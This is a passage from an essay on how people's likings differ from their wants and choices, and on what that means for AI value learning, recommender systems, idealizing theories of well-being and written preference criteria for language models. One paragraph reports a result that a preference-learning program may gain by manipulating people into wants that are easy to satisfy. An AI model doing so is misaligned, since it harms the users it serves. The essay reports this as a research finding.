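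Armstrong and Mindermann argue well that the sensible explanation is more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture. They do prove the result about minus signs, assuming a programming language that can express simple operations briefly. That result is enough to show that we can't tell love of rain from hatred of it by preferring the simpler explanation.

### What the neighbour assumes

Joan's neighbour can still work out that Joan likes the rain. People judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, for example that others mostly move towards what they like, or that a drunk person is more likely to make mistakes. A machine with the same assumptions could draw the same conclusions, so the proof leaves value learning possible as long as somebody supplies those assumptions.

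They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. These motives are opposites in this hand, since one requires her to win and the other requires her to lose. We could tell them apart if we could see whether she decided by counting cards or by watching his face, although we would still have to know which process in her head was which. In real life we would watch what she did when she glimpsed his cards, but we would rely on the same human assumptions to interpret that too.

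These assumptions have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. It is also unclear how a machine could learn the assumptions by watching people judge one another. Those judgments are behaviour too and could fit more than one set of assumptions, so programmers would have to give the machine some assumptions to start with.

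For most everyday likings, the shared assumptions are probably good enough. The logical possibility of a backwards planner is not a good reason to doubt that Joan enjoys the smell. The more practical worry is that one of the most natural assumptions, that people go after what they enjoy, is sometimes false.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge, whose research Tanyi cites, and Terry Robinson have spent decades showing that an animal can want something without liking it. They review the evidence in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016). Rats can't say what they like, but they lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson measure liking by these expressions, and wanting by what the animal will approach, work for or eat.

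Many scientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet they licked their lips at sugar just as before. In the opposite kind of experiment, electrical stimulation made rats eat much more, but they didn't seem to like the food any better.

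In a 2013 experiment, rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would squirt into their mouths. They hated it and shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it. They had only ever found the solution disgusting, so they wanted it before they could have learned to like it.

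The evidence in humans is less clear. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, but they don't necessarily report enjoying these activities more. In experiments with drug users, lowering dopamine has reduced how much they want more of the drug but not how much pleasure they say it gives them.

Brain lesions, electrodes and addictive drugs are extreme cases, which show that wanting and liking can separate but not that they usually do. A rat's lip-licking is also different from a person's conscious enjoyment, though it's hard to think of a better measure in an animal that can't talk. Most people who order coffee ice cream do like it. But anyone who infers likings from choices will sometimes mistake a craving for a liking, most likely with products designed to be hard to put down.

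### Clicks

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or songs to show each user. Companies usually train these systems to predict and increase engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent watching. They treat engagement as a revealed preference. If a man watches forty short videos in a row, the system will show him more of the same kind.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. His impulses may keep him scrolling when, on reflection, he would rather have stopped. If a company changes its feed and he stays longer, it can't tell from his viewing time whether the videos became better or just harder to leave. This is only a model, but it fits the familiar experience of finishing a bowl of crisps and wishing the host had taken it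 away.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for several hundred users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm picked more posts that were emotional and hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. When asked, users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

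The survey answers may not show what these people like any better than their clicks do. A man might enjoy an angry post about his opponents but be ashamed to ask for another. His answer would then reflect a principle, like the order of the woman who gives up veal, while his click would come closer to what he likes. The study does show that the two kinds of evidence can conflict, so a company that counts only clicks is choosing one over the other. Milli and colleagues also found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it might also have shown people more of their own side's views.

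Recommender systems also affect the choices they learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative advertisements for a product, records that they buy it and concludes that they really like it. They show mathematically that if a program gives even a small probability to the idea that manipulated people still want whatever they choose, it may do best by its own estimate when it manipulates them. It can push people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, and then satisfy those wants.

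Brute likings are especially easy to confuse with cravings that a feed has created. If a feed gives Joan a craving for videos of people squeezing spots, she may not be able to tell it from a taste of her own. She could ask herself whether she is glad afterwards that she watched the videos, which her clicks don't show.

### Songs in a scanner

If neither choices nor answers are reliable, perhaps scientists could look for likings in the brain. For *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, Berns and Moore (2011) reused brain scans from their earlier study of teenagers listening to music. In late 2006 the researchers had downloaded 120 songs by little-known or unsigned musicians from MySpace. Thirty-two teenagers each heard 15-second clips of 60 songs from their three favourite genres and rated how much they liked each one. Five moved too much or had unusable scans, which left 27, aged 12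 to 17.

Berns and Moore first looked for parts of the brain that were more active when people heard songs with higher average ratings. One was the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward. Later, in May 2010, they looked for the songs' sales figures and found them for 87 songs. According to Scientific American's *Brain Scans Predict Pop Hits*, the overwhelming majority of the songs had sold poorly.

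Activity in the teenagers' nucleus accumbens correlated at 0.32 with the songs' later sales, measured on a scale that reduced the influence of a few big sellers. Without one outlying song, the correlation was 0.27. The teenagers' liking ratings correlated with sales at only 0.11, which could easily be chance.

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in sales. When Berns and Moore counted any song that sold at least 15,000 copies as a hit, a model that used activity in the accumbens and one other region correctly identified 80% of the flops but only 30% of the hits. They didn't report testing whether the brain measure was better than the ratings by more than chance, and with just 87 songs, a gap between 0.32 and 0.11 isn't strong evidence that it was. Most of the sales were of albums, which people may have bought for other songs. According to Discover's *What Makes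 a Song Commercially Successful?*, Antonio Rangel, Bernheim's co-author, said "I would not invest in a company based on this", though he thought scans might be a useful addition to surveys and focus groups.

Later studies give the finding some support, though they didn't repeat it. Salimpoor, van den Bosch and colleagues (2013), in *Interactions Between the Nucleus Accumbens and Auditory Cortices Predict Music Reward Value*, scanned people hearing music for the first time and found that activity in the nucleus accumbens best predicted how much they would pay for a song. But the study measured the listeners' own bids, not sales to the public. Alexander Genevsky and colleagues came closer in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), which scanned people deciding whether to fund projects on the website Kickstarter. Activity in the same region helped forecast which projects were later funded, whereas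 the volunteers' own decisions did not.

The scans may partly have picked up wanting rather than liking, because the nucleus accumbens is one of the places where Berridge and Robinson's rats lost their dopamine and stopped wanting food while still liking sugar. That would help explain why the scans predicted sales, which depend on what people want enough to pay for. Sales also depend on luck and on what other people are buying, as Salganik and colleagues found with their download charts. The ratings may still have been a good record of what those 27 teenagers enjoyed, even though they failed to predict the market, so these results don't show that scans reveal people's likings better than their own reports do.

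Berns and Moore's method still depends on ratings, since they chose the nucleus accumbens for the way its activity rose with them. They also averaged across everyone who heard a song, so they didn't test whether they could tell from a scan what an individual teenager liked. To encourage honest ratings, they gave each participant a CD of the songs he or she had rated highest.

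## Should a liking be corrected by information and reflection?

The teenagers in Berns and Moore's scanner heard only 15 seconds of each song. Some of them would probably have changed their ratings after hearing the rest, and the later ratings would have been a better guide to which songs to buy. Idealizing theories apply this idea to everything a person might want. On these theories, something is good for a person if, and because, they would favour it after certain improvements, such as learning more facts or reasoning more carefully.

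An idealizing theorist thinks that friendship is good for people because they would want it if they were better informed. Someone who thinks that friendship is valuable whatever anyone feels about it could agree that every well-informed person would want friends, but would deny that this is why friendship is good.

In *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), Sobel allows "procedural" improvements, such as removing contradictions and false beliefs, but not "substantive" ones, such as coming to want whatever is worth wanting, because those would build the answer into the theory. A procedure can still be arbitrary. For example, a theory that counted only what people want on Tuesdays wouldn't favour any particular object, but nobody would accept it. Sobel thinks a good procedure has to bring out what the person really cares about.

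### Three tests for Joan

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, with nobody praising or blaming them. For example, a man who went hungry as a child might lose his urge to hoard tins of food if he reminded himself each time he reached for one that he will never go short again.

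Under Brandt's test, Joan would have to think about soil bacteria, geosmin and her childhood on the farm whenever she went to open the window. She would probably still want to smell the rain. But if the thought of bacteria disgusted her and the desire faded, Brandt would have to call the desire irrational, although nothing she had thought about counts against the smell. Allan Gibbard made this kind of objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone who thought vividly enough about what goes on in other people's digestive tracts might never want to eat in company again, but it doesn't follow that he is irrational to enjoy dinner with his friends. Brandt's test shows how facts would affect a desire, but a fact can weaken a desire without being a reason against it.

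Peter Railton instead treats a person's fully informed self as an adviser. Something is good for the person if this self, free of mistakes in reasoning, would want their actual self to want it. In a 1986 article, Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

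A fully informed Joan might know that damp air will make the actual Joan cough tonight, and advise her to keep the window shut. That would change what Joan should do about the smell, but it wouldn't show that she was wrong to love it. Her informed self would want her to lose the liking only if it harmed her, and wouldn't have to share it. Even if knowing everything had made rain boring to the informed Joan, she could see that the actual Joan loves it and tell her to enjoy the storm. Railton did insist that a person's good must have some connection with her own attitudes. Sobel quotes him as saying that without one we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

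David Lewis (1999) argues in *Dispositional theories of value* that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defines valuing something as desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions as imagining it as fully as possible. For example, an addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it.

To take this test, Joan would imagine her life with and without her love of rain. She would probably want to keep it, so the smell of rain would pass. The stranger at the ice-cream counter might not care whether he went on preferring coffee to vanilla. Coffee ice cream would then fail Lewis's test, although it would still make sense for him to order it. Many likings are too slight for people to have any opinion about them. Others embarrass people. If a man is ashamed of enjoying sentimental songs and wishes he didn't, the songs aren't among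 his values, but they still cheer him up.

### Why improve an attitude at all?

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists cannot justify any of these improvements. Sobel (2009) sets out Enoch's challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. If I want to know the time, I should make sure my watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what my watch shows. But if the position of the hands determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since any reading would be correct. Subjectivists believe that people's attitudes make things good for them, so Enoch asks why those attitudes would need improving.

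Subjectivists could stop correcting people's desires and rely on what people actually want, but they would then have to say that a man who mistakes petrol for gin would benefit from drinking it. Enoch thinks subjectivists correct desires to avoid such results, adjusting their theory to match answers they already believed. He exempts subjectivists who admit to revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many of the best-known subjectivists do admit this.

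Sobel also replies more directly, using the example of a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They could do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour she ought to prefer. These precautions help her grasp an independent fact about what each flavour tastes like, not about which one is best. Once she knows how they taste, her own response settles which one is best. As in Sobel's pineapple example, information makes a desire more fully a desire for its real object.

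This seems right about flavours. Nobody feels that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is imposing an alien standard. The reply is less clear about which facts someone needs. Consider a man who loves sausages and would rather not hear how a factory makes them. If the object of his liking is the taste, he has nothing to learn, because he already knows exactly how they taste. If the object is eating a certain kind of animal product, then how the factory makes them is relevant. Sobel's principle that an attitude should respond to its object as it really is doesn't settle which of these the object is, so we have to ask what the man cares about. Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

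Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, accepts Sobel's reply for at most part of the theory of what is good for a person, and sees no way to extend it to morality or beauty. Kauppinen instead draws on Hume and Adam Smith to explain why people correct their attitudes. Acting on every immediate response leads to results that are bad by people's own standards, such as broken marriages, poor health and garish wallpaper. So people learn to discount some responses and trust others, depending on the problem. They consider how things would look to an impartial spectator to get along with others, listen to experienced critics to avoid boredom, and gather information and think ahead to serve their own long-term interests.

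On this view, Joan should correct a liking if acting on it would turn out badly for her. Suppose she loves a loud wallpaper in the shop but would be sick of it within months. More experience with wallpaper could help her avoid that mistake. But if she would go on loving it for thirty years, it is hard to see what problem a correction would solve, even if a critic disliked the wallpaper.

Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealization have both missed that it can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. He believes that subjectivism requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), he starts from what people believe is good for them, not what they want, and requires these beliefs to be coherent and complete. Suppose Joan believes that harmless enjoyment is good for her and knows that she enjoys the smell of rain,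 but has never thought of the smell as good for her. Making her beliefs coherent and complete would lead her to add that it is, even if she knew nothing about the chemistry of the smell.

For brute likings, though, what is good for someone seems to depend on the liking itself rather than on beliefs about what is good. Sobel thinks that chocolate ice cream is better for him than vanilla, and that his liking it more is a more plausible reason for this than his believing it to be better. A toddler who loves splashing in puddles benefits from it long before she has any beliefs about what is good for her.

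### When there is little left to learn

Idealizing theorists usually discuss wants, and people often want things they haven't yet experienced. Parfit pointed out that people can't like something in advance in this way. When Joan stands at the window, she is already experiencing the smell, and no lecture or experiment could acquaint her with it any better. Sobel similarly observes that in matters of mere taste, people have unusually good access to the facts they would need. Enoch's challenge hardly arises for such a liking, because the actual attitude and the improved one are usually the same.

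Joan could still make mistakes. She might wrongly predict that she will enjoy the smell just as much in a city, or not notice that a cold has dulled her sense of smell. She might also be wrong about what she is smelling. Suppose no rain has fallen, and a neighbour has been spraying mitti attar, a perfume that imitates wet earth. When Joan finds out, she can go on enjoying the smell if she loves it for itself, but if she loves it as a sign that the storm has come, the news will rightly spoil her enjoyment.

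Information matters most when a liking depends partly on a belief. For example, a man might love to see his puppy happy, then learn that it is a robot with no feelings. He may still enjoy its soft ears, but part of his pleasure depended on there being a happy dog. Learning the truth can correct that part without changing his enjoyment of the ears.

A person can also know too much. Full information about every way her life might go would include what each life feels like to live. Sobel, who once criticized full-information theories, gives the example of first kisses. Nobody can try all her possible first kisses to find out what they would be like, because after one she has already kissed someone. Some subjectivists avoid this problem by judging each life separately, by how strong the person's desires in it are and how many of them come true, so nobody has to compare whole lives.

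The same difficulty affects John Stuart Mill's test, which ranks two options by the preference of someone fully acquainted with both. Years of training may leave a wine expert unable to enjoy cheap wine, and then he no longer knows what a beginner is enjoying, even though he has drunk enough of both cheap and fine wine to seem an ideal judge. He can reliably say which wine is more complex, but if he tells the beginner that her cheap wine isn't really pleasant, he is only reporting that he doesn't enjoy it himself.

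### Whose improvements?

Correcting Joan's attitudes requires a way to decide which changes count as improvements, and this quickly leads to a circle. If we use her present attitudes to decide, those attitudes escape correction, and they may conflict anyway. If we use her improved attitudes, we first need to know how to improve them. A club that can't agree on a voting system would face the same problem if it were told to choose one by the best voting system. The improved Joan's approval of how she changed isn't enough either, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

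This is a serious problem for acquired tastes. Most people dislike whisky at first, and those who persevere are usually glad they did. Their gladness doesn't prove that the taste is worth acquiring, since many smokers could once have said the same about cigarettes. If a machine produced such bliss that everyone who tried it came to believe nothing else was worth doing, they might have discovered how good the experience is or they might have become addicted, and asking them wouldn't help us decide which. The problem doesn't affect Joan's existing liking for the rain, because she can enjoy it without first approving of any procedure.

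Even if everyone agreed on a procedure for correcting likings, it might not give a single answer, because what Joan ends up wanting could depend on the order in which she learns things. If her first opera was a good *Carmen*, she might become an opera lover. If it was long and gloomy and she had a bad seat, she might go to blues clubs instead. Learning every fact about music wouldn't settle which of these two women is the ideal Joan. She may also become stranger the more we improve her. Suppose an improved Joan with a vastly larger brain recommended filling the world with tiny flickering mirrors instead of puppies playing in the grass. The actual Joan couldn't tell whether this adviser had understood something wonderful or had turned into someone else.

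One response is to tolerate a good deal of vagueness. Perhaps none of the plausible improved Joans wants to eat bricks, and that is enough to rule it out. Vagueness does little harm in matters of taste. If one path leads her to opera and another to the blues, she may well have a good life on either. The problem is more serious when the possible selves disagree about something like whether to have children.

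Consulting a hypothetical self is also somewhat passive. Suppose Joan reaches ideal conditions, knows every fact, and asks what she should do. If the answer is "whatever you would do in ideal conditions", she has learned nothing and still has to choose. An ideal self may be a useful adviser, but people have to decide some things for themselves.

For likings themselves this is barely a problem, because Joan doesn't choose to find the rain delightful. It would be odd to call her taste infallible, since a taste can't be right or wrong. But she can choose which tastes to cultivate. She can keep trying whisky, or take her daughter to the opera every winter in the hope that they both come to love it. If she hasn't decided what sort of life she wants, a better-informed version of her can't have decided it already.

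### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these predicted wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an action than to bring one about.

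A simple example of his involves two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A man asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. He has decided to take A, but he wants the diamond, so a helpful AI would give him B.

Joan's love of rain contains no such error. Thinking faster wouldn't give her a reason for it or against it. More years among other people might strengthen or weaken the taste, but there is no obvious reason to expect either. Since reflection would neither support the liking nor remove it, its fate depends on which rule the AI follows. Keeping only the attitudes that people would endorse with reasons would discard nearly all brute likings, while removing only those that people would reject would keep nearly all of them. The second rule seems much better, because reflection gives people no reason for or against a taste for coffee or vanilla, and discarding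 every such taste would leave them with very little to enjoy.

Even if Joan's liking survived, it wouldn't be something humanity wants. Her neighbour may think wet earth smells musty, so there would be no shared wish for a world that smells of rain. But people might well agree that everyone should be able to enjoy their own harmless tastes. An AI acting on that wish would have to find out what Joan in particular likes, which it couldn't work out by reasoning about humanity as a whole.

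The clause about the people we wish we were is more troubling. The man who is ashamed of his sentimental songs wishes he had better taste, so the AI might predict a version of him who never plays them. But the wish is just another of his attitudes, and it isn't obvious why it should override the liking. If he thought about the shame, he might trace it to a sarcastic older brother and go on enjoying the songs without it.

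### The opera lover

Suppose a man loves opera and fine wine and detests Britney Spears and cheap sparkling wine. A scientist offers to rewire his brain so that he would happily listen to Britney Spears for hours. He believes the scientist and accepts that he would enjoy himself enormously, but the idea still appals him.

He isn't missing any information, at least of the ordinary kind. If there are no reasons for liking one thing more than another, as Parfit thought was true of sensations, it may seem that only the amount of pleasure should matter to him. A Beethoven symphony would then matter only for the pleasure it gives, like a very good cheesecake, and he should accept the operation if he would like the pop music more.

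One answer is that he admires opera as well as liking it, and there can be reasons to admire something even if there are none to like it. This fits what people would probably say about simpler tastes. If the stranger were moving to an island where the only ice cream was vanilla, he might gladly let someone switch his preference from coffee to vanilla.

But admiration can't be the whole explanation. The man who loves his damp home town doesn't think it is better than other places, yet he would surely refuse an operation that made him love a drier town with a hospital instead. People can be attached to a brute liking as part of who they are. Lewis's theory explains this well, because the man wants to go on loving the town, just as the opera lover wants to go on loving opera.

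To be fully informed, Railton's adviser would have to know what it is like to adore Britney Spears, and the obvious way to learn that is to have the operation. An adviser who had been through it might recommend it warmly, but one who had not would be ignorant of the pleasure it brings. The theory can therefore support either answer, depending on how we inform the adviser, so the opera lover has no reason to treat either as a correction.

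He would be entitled to say no. His tastes can still change, and will a little in any case. If he spent a year driving his daughter to school with her music playing, he might find himself humming along in the second term. He would have no cause for complaint, because he could have asked her to turn it off at any time that year. But the operation would replace the attitudes that might have led him to object.

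### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unknowingly adjust to what they can get. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and with learning from experience. For example, someone who has lived in both the city and the country may have learned that he prefers the country. That preference should last once he is free to move, but it should reverse if he was only resigned to the country.

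The fox has a false belief about the grapes' flavour because he has never tasted them, and a single grape would correct it. But suppose a woman grew up during a wartime shortage and came to love chicory coffee because there was no other kind. When real coffee returns to the shops, she drinks it for a month and still prefers chicory. The shortage caused her liking, but she now knows both drinks and has nothing left to correct. If she had refused to try real coffee because she thought it wasn't for people like her, her case would be closer to the fox's.

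The woman's enjoyment of her chicory doesn't excuse whoever caused the shortage. We can accept that her pleasure is real and still think she should have had a choice. People who have adapted to very little may say they are content, and a government that looked only at their contentment would conclude that they needed nothing.

Advertising raises a similar worry. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that companies create many of the wants they satisfy, so satisfying them does people less good than it seems. Friedrich Hayek replied that almost all wants beyond the most basic come from other people. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but literature isn't worthless. Hayek's reply shows that a want's origin isn't enough to discredit it.

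An advertisement can change what someone believes, wants or likes. If it convinces a teenager that a fizzy drink will make him popular, he has a false belief, which he can lose. If it gives him a craving for a drink he doesn't enjoy, he wants something without liking it. In a 1975 experiment on scarcity, Stephen Worchel and colleagues found that people thought biscuits more desirable when the jar held two rather than ten, but no tastier. Sales phrases such as "last few remaining" may mostly work in this way. Sometimes, though, the drink does come to taste better to the teenager, perhaps because years of cheerful advertisements have made him fond of it. He then has a brute liking like any other. He might still decide, after working out what he spends on the brand, that it isn't worth the money.

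### Tastes that evolution explains

Most people like sweet food, and a common explanation is that sugar was a scarce and useful source of energy for their ancestors. Some philosophers use such explanations to cast doubt on moral beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce the idea with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Natural selection shaped what people value by favouring whatever helped them to reproduce, which, according to these arguments, had nothing to do with which values are correct.

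The argument works only against beliefs. If the pill had made you enjoy looking at pictures of baobabs, learning about the pill wouldn't show that you were mistaken, because enjoying a picture makes no claim about Australia. Dale and Saad make a related point about etiquette. Nobody thinks evolution could debunk the rules of etiquette, because people's attitudes determine those rules, and different attitudes would have produced different rules. A sweet tooth is even harder to debunk. A dentist can give someone good reasons to eat less sugar, but the evolutionary history of the liking doesn't make sugar less sweet or the pleasure less real.

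On idealizing theories, the evolutionary origin of a belief can still count against it. Dale and Saad imagine a person who thinks that wasting food is always wrong, on a view where moral truth depends on what people would believe after full reflection. If learning how evolution produced the belief would lead her to drop it, then the evolutionary facts count against it. The same could happen to a liking. A man might learn that he warms most readily to faces like those of his own family because his ancestors depended on their relatives. He might then come to distrust the feeling, especially when he is hiring staff. However, his wish to be fair would correct the liking, and he would only have learned from the evolutionary explanation where to apply that wish. He would have no reason to give up the same warmth when looking through a family album.

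An AI system might not notice this difference. Dale and Saad worry about a system that has learned to accept one debunking argument, such as the argument that people rank humans above other animals only because of an inherited tribal instinct. It might then apply the lesson too widely and also discard people's belief that their friends and family matter. Barring the system from considering such arguments would probably not work, since a capable system with internet access could find them itself. A system that mistook likings for beliefs might explain Joan's love of rain by her ancestors' need for water, conclude that she has no grounds for it, and stop counting it among the things she values, even though she never claimed to have grounds.

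## How much of what people like can be put into words for a model?

Developers could easily write Joan's love of rain into a list of criteria for a language model. It is less clear how much of a person's liking for a short story or a joke they could put into words.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from people's choices between pairs of texts. A language model looks at each pair and suggests principles that might explain why somebody picked one text over the other, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each principle points to the text that the person picked. It then drops the principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and the rest form a short constitution. To test the constitution, the researchers give it to a model and count how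 many of the picks the model can reproduce.

The researchers first tested the method on invented choices that followed three rules, such as preferring lemon ice cream to raspberry. From 30 pairs, it often recovered principles close to those rules. In a harder test, the researchers reversed people's verdicts on 648 pairs of chatbot answers. A model with no constitution matched 34% of the reversed verdicts. With a constitution based on half of the pairs, it matched 61% of the reversed verdicts on the other half.

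Findeis and colleagues describe their constitutions as lossy and note that different constitutions could fit the same choices. But we can't tell from a score of 61% how much is lost, because some choices are careless and no method could predict them all. We also need to know how well a predictor could do without having to put anything into words, which Spangher and colleagues set out to measure.

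### Three predictors

Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments, which they divide into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected verdicts that people had already given, rather than asking anyone to compare texts. These verdicts include upvotes for stories on Reddit, a conference's decisions about papers, and newspapers' decisions about which press releases to cover. Only 16 million of the judgments are individual records. The rest are totals of votes, likes and other engagement.

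For each task, the researchers built three predictors of which texts people favoured. The first uses only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or how long a story's paragraphs are. The second, the articulated model, also uses criteria written in words. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion, and the articulated model combines the scores without seeing the text. The third, the full model, learns directly from the texts and people's verdicts, and can also use the scores. It can therefore use features of the texts that nobody has described.

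The researchers compare the predictors by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly drawn preferred text above a randomly drawn dispreferred one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the articulated model's.

A gap could appear because the criteria are poor, or because the full model is picking up something unrelated to what readers like. Most of the study goes into ruling out these two explanations.

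### Searching for criteria

The researchers looked for criteria with four existing automatic methods. In one, a language model reads some texts along with their verdicts and proposes criteria, then proposes more after being shown the texts whose verdicts those criteria failed to predict. The researchers also used 53,413 criteria that people had written for rubrics, professional guides and online communities. The most useful criteria for stories included "micro-tension keeps pages turning" and "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". The researchers then reworded the instructions for each criterion, without using the verdicts, to help the judge apply it reliably.

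To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If nearly every butterfly in today's net belongs to a species we have already caught, few species are left to find. Their bound on the value of the missing criteria is

G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is the improvement from the latest round of searching and μ is the share of that round's proposals that no earlier round had produced. Suppose the latest round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new. The missing criteria would then add at most 0.004 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.003.

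This assumes that a search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked the bound by cutting their searches short at 30 points, and what the later rounds had added never exceeded it. For five tasks, though, the bound was above 0.05, so further searching might still narrow those gaps.

### Good stories and good timing

The full model might predict upvotes from clues that have nothing to do with a story's quality. To find such clues, the researchers shuffled the words of each text. A criterion that still predicts the verdict after shuffling is measuring vocabulary, length or formatting. They also compared texts only with others from the same period or on the same topic, to see whether a criterion only tracked period or topic. They then asked a language model whether each criterion concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances. To check that their tests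 worked, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests detected the mark.

They deleted some of these clues from the texts, such as notices left by bots. For others, they compared only texts that shared the clue, or subtracted the part of a model's score that the clue could predict.

The stories come from a Reddit forum where people reply to writing prompts. With eight criteria, the articulated model scored 0.607. With 144 it reached 0.665, and adding more would hardly have helped, because the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. The full model scored 0.792. To find the articulable share, we subtract the 0.5 that guessing would earn from each score and divide:

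(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%.

The written criteria and programs therefore account for 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing. But when the researchers subtracted everything that 70 spurious clues could predict, the full model's score fell to 0.737:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.737 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.237 ≈ 70%.

The share that words don't capture falls from 43% to 30% if we subtract the effect of the clues. The lower figure is probably too low, because the subtraction also removes some real quality. For instance, longer stories may get more votes partly because they are better.

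Timing is also a concern. A story's posting time and its place in the thread together predicted upvotes at 0.829, better than the full model did from reading the story. Among stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap remained but was about 30% smaller.

The evidence is weaker for most other tasks. The researchers subtracted spurious clues in 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the articulated model in only three. In one of those three, the lead was too small to mean much. The other two were the stories and the citations of academic papers. Spangher and colleagues say the remaining ten results are uninformative because the subtraction is so severe. That is reasonable, but we still don't know how much of those ten gaps has to do with what people like.

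### From code to jokes

The table gives one task from each field, before any subtraction. The articulated model's scores include the programs.

| Field | What the models predict | Programs | Articulated model | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether a project accepts a proposed change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers on a question site | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
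| Law | Whether an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Academic research | Citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Journalism | Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Fiction | Upvotes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Humour | Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

Even in mathematics, people judge answers by more than correctness. Programs that checked answers for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. Criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" predicted this better.

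The articulable share for jokes was 85%, which surprised the researchers because they had expected jokes to be among the hardest texts to judge by written criteria. Programs typically recovered only 30% of what the full model could predict about humour. So a language model can apply a description of what makes jokes funny, even though a program can't easily check whether a joke is funny.

This result explains only part of what makes jokes funny. One of the two strongest criteria, whether the joke had a misdirection and a reveal, does describe something about how jokes are built. The other, whether the joke was likely to be shared, is little help to a judge who lacks a sense of what people find funny. The researchers themselves say that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. The same is true in everyday life, where an old friend may need to hear only "You'd like it, it's your sort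 of humour", which would be useless to a stranger.

### Crowds and juries

Written criteria came closest to the full model when experts picked a few winners from a large pool. The median gap was 0.022 for these tasks, compared with 0.044 for decisions to accept or reject a text and 0.047 for crowd votes. In fiction, the articulated model predicted a yearly list of the best very short stories at least as well as the full model did, although neither predicted it well. In academic research, results differed much less between kinds of judgment. The articulable share was 58% for citations, 61% for a conference's decisions to accept papers, and 64% for the papers it singled out for special attention.

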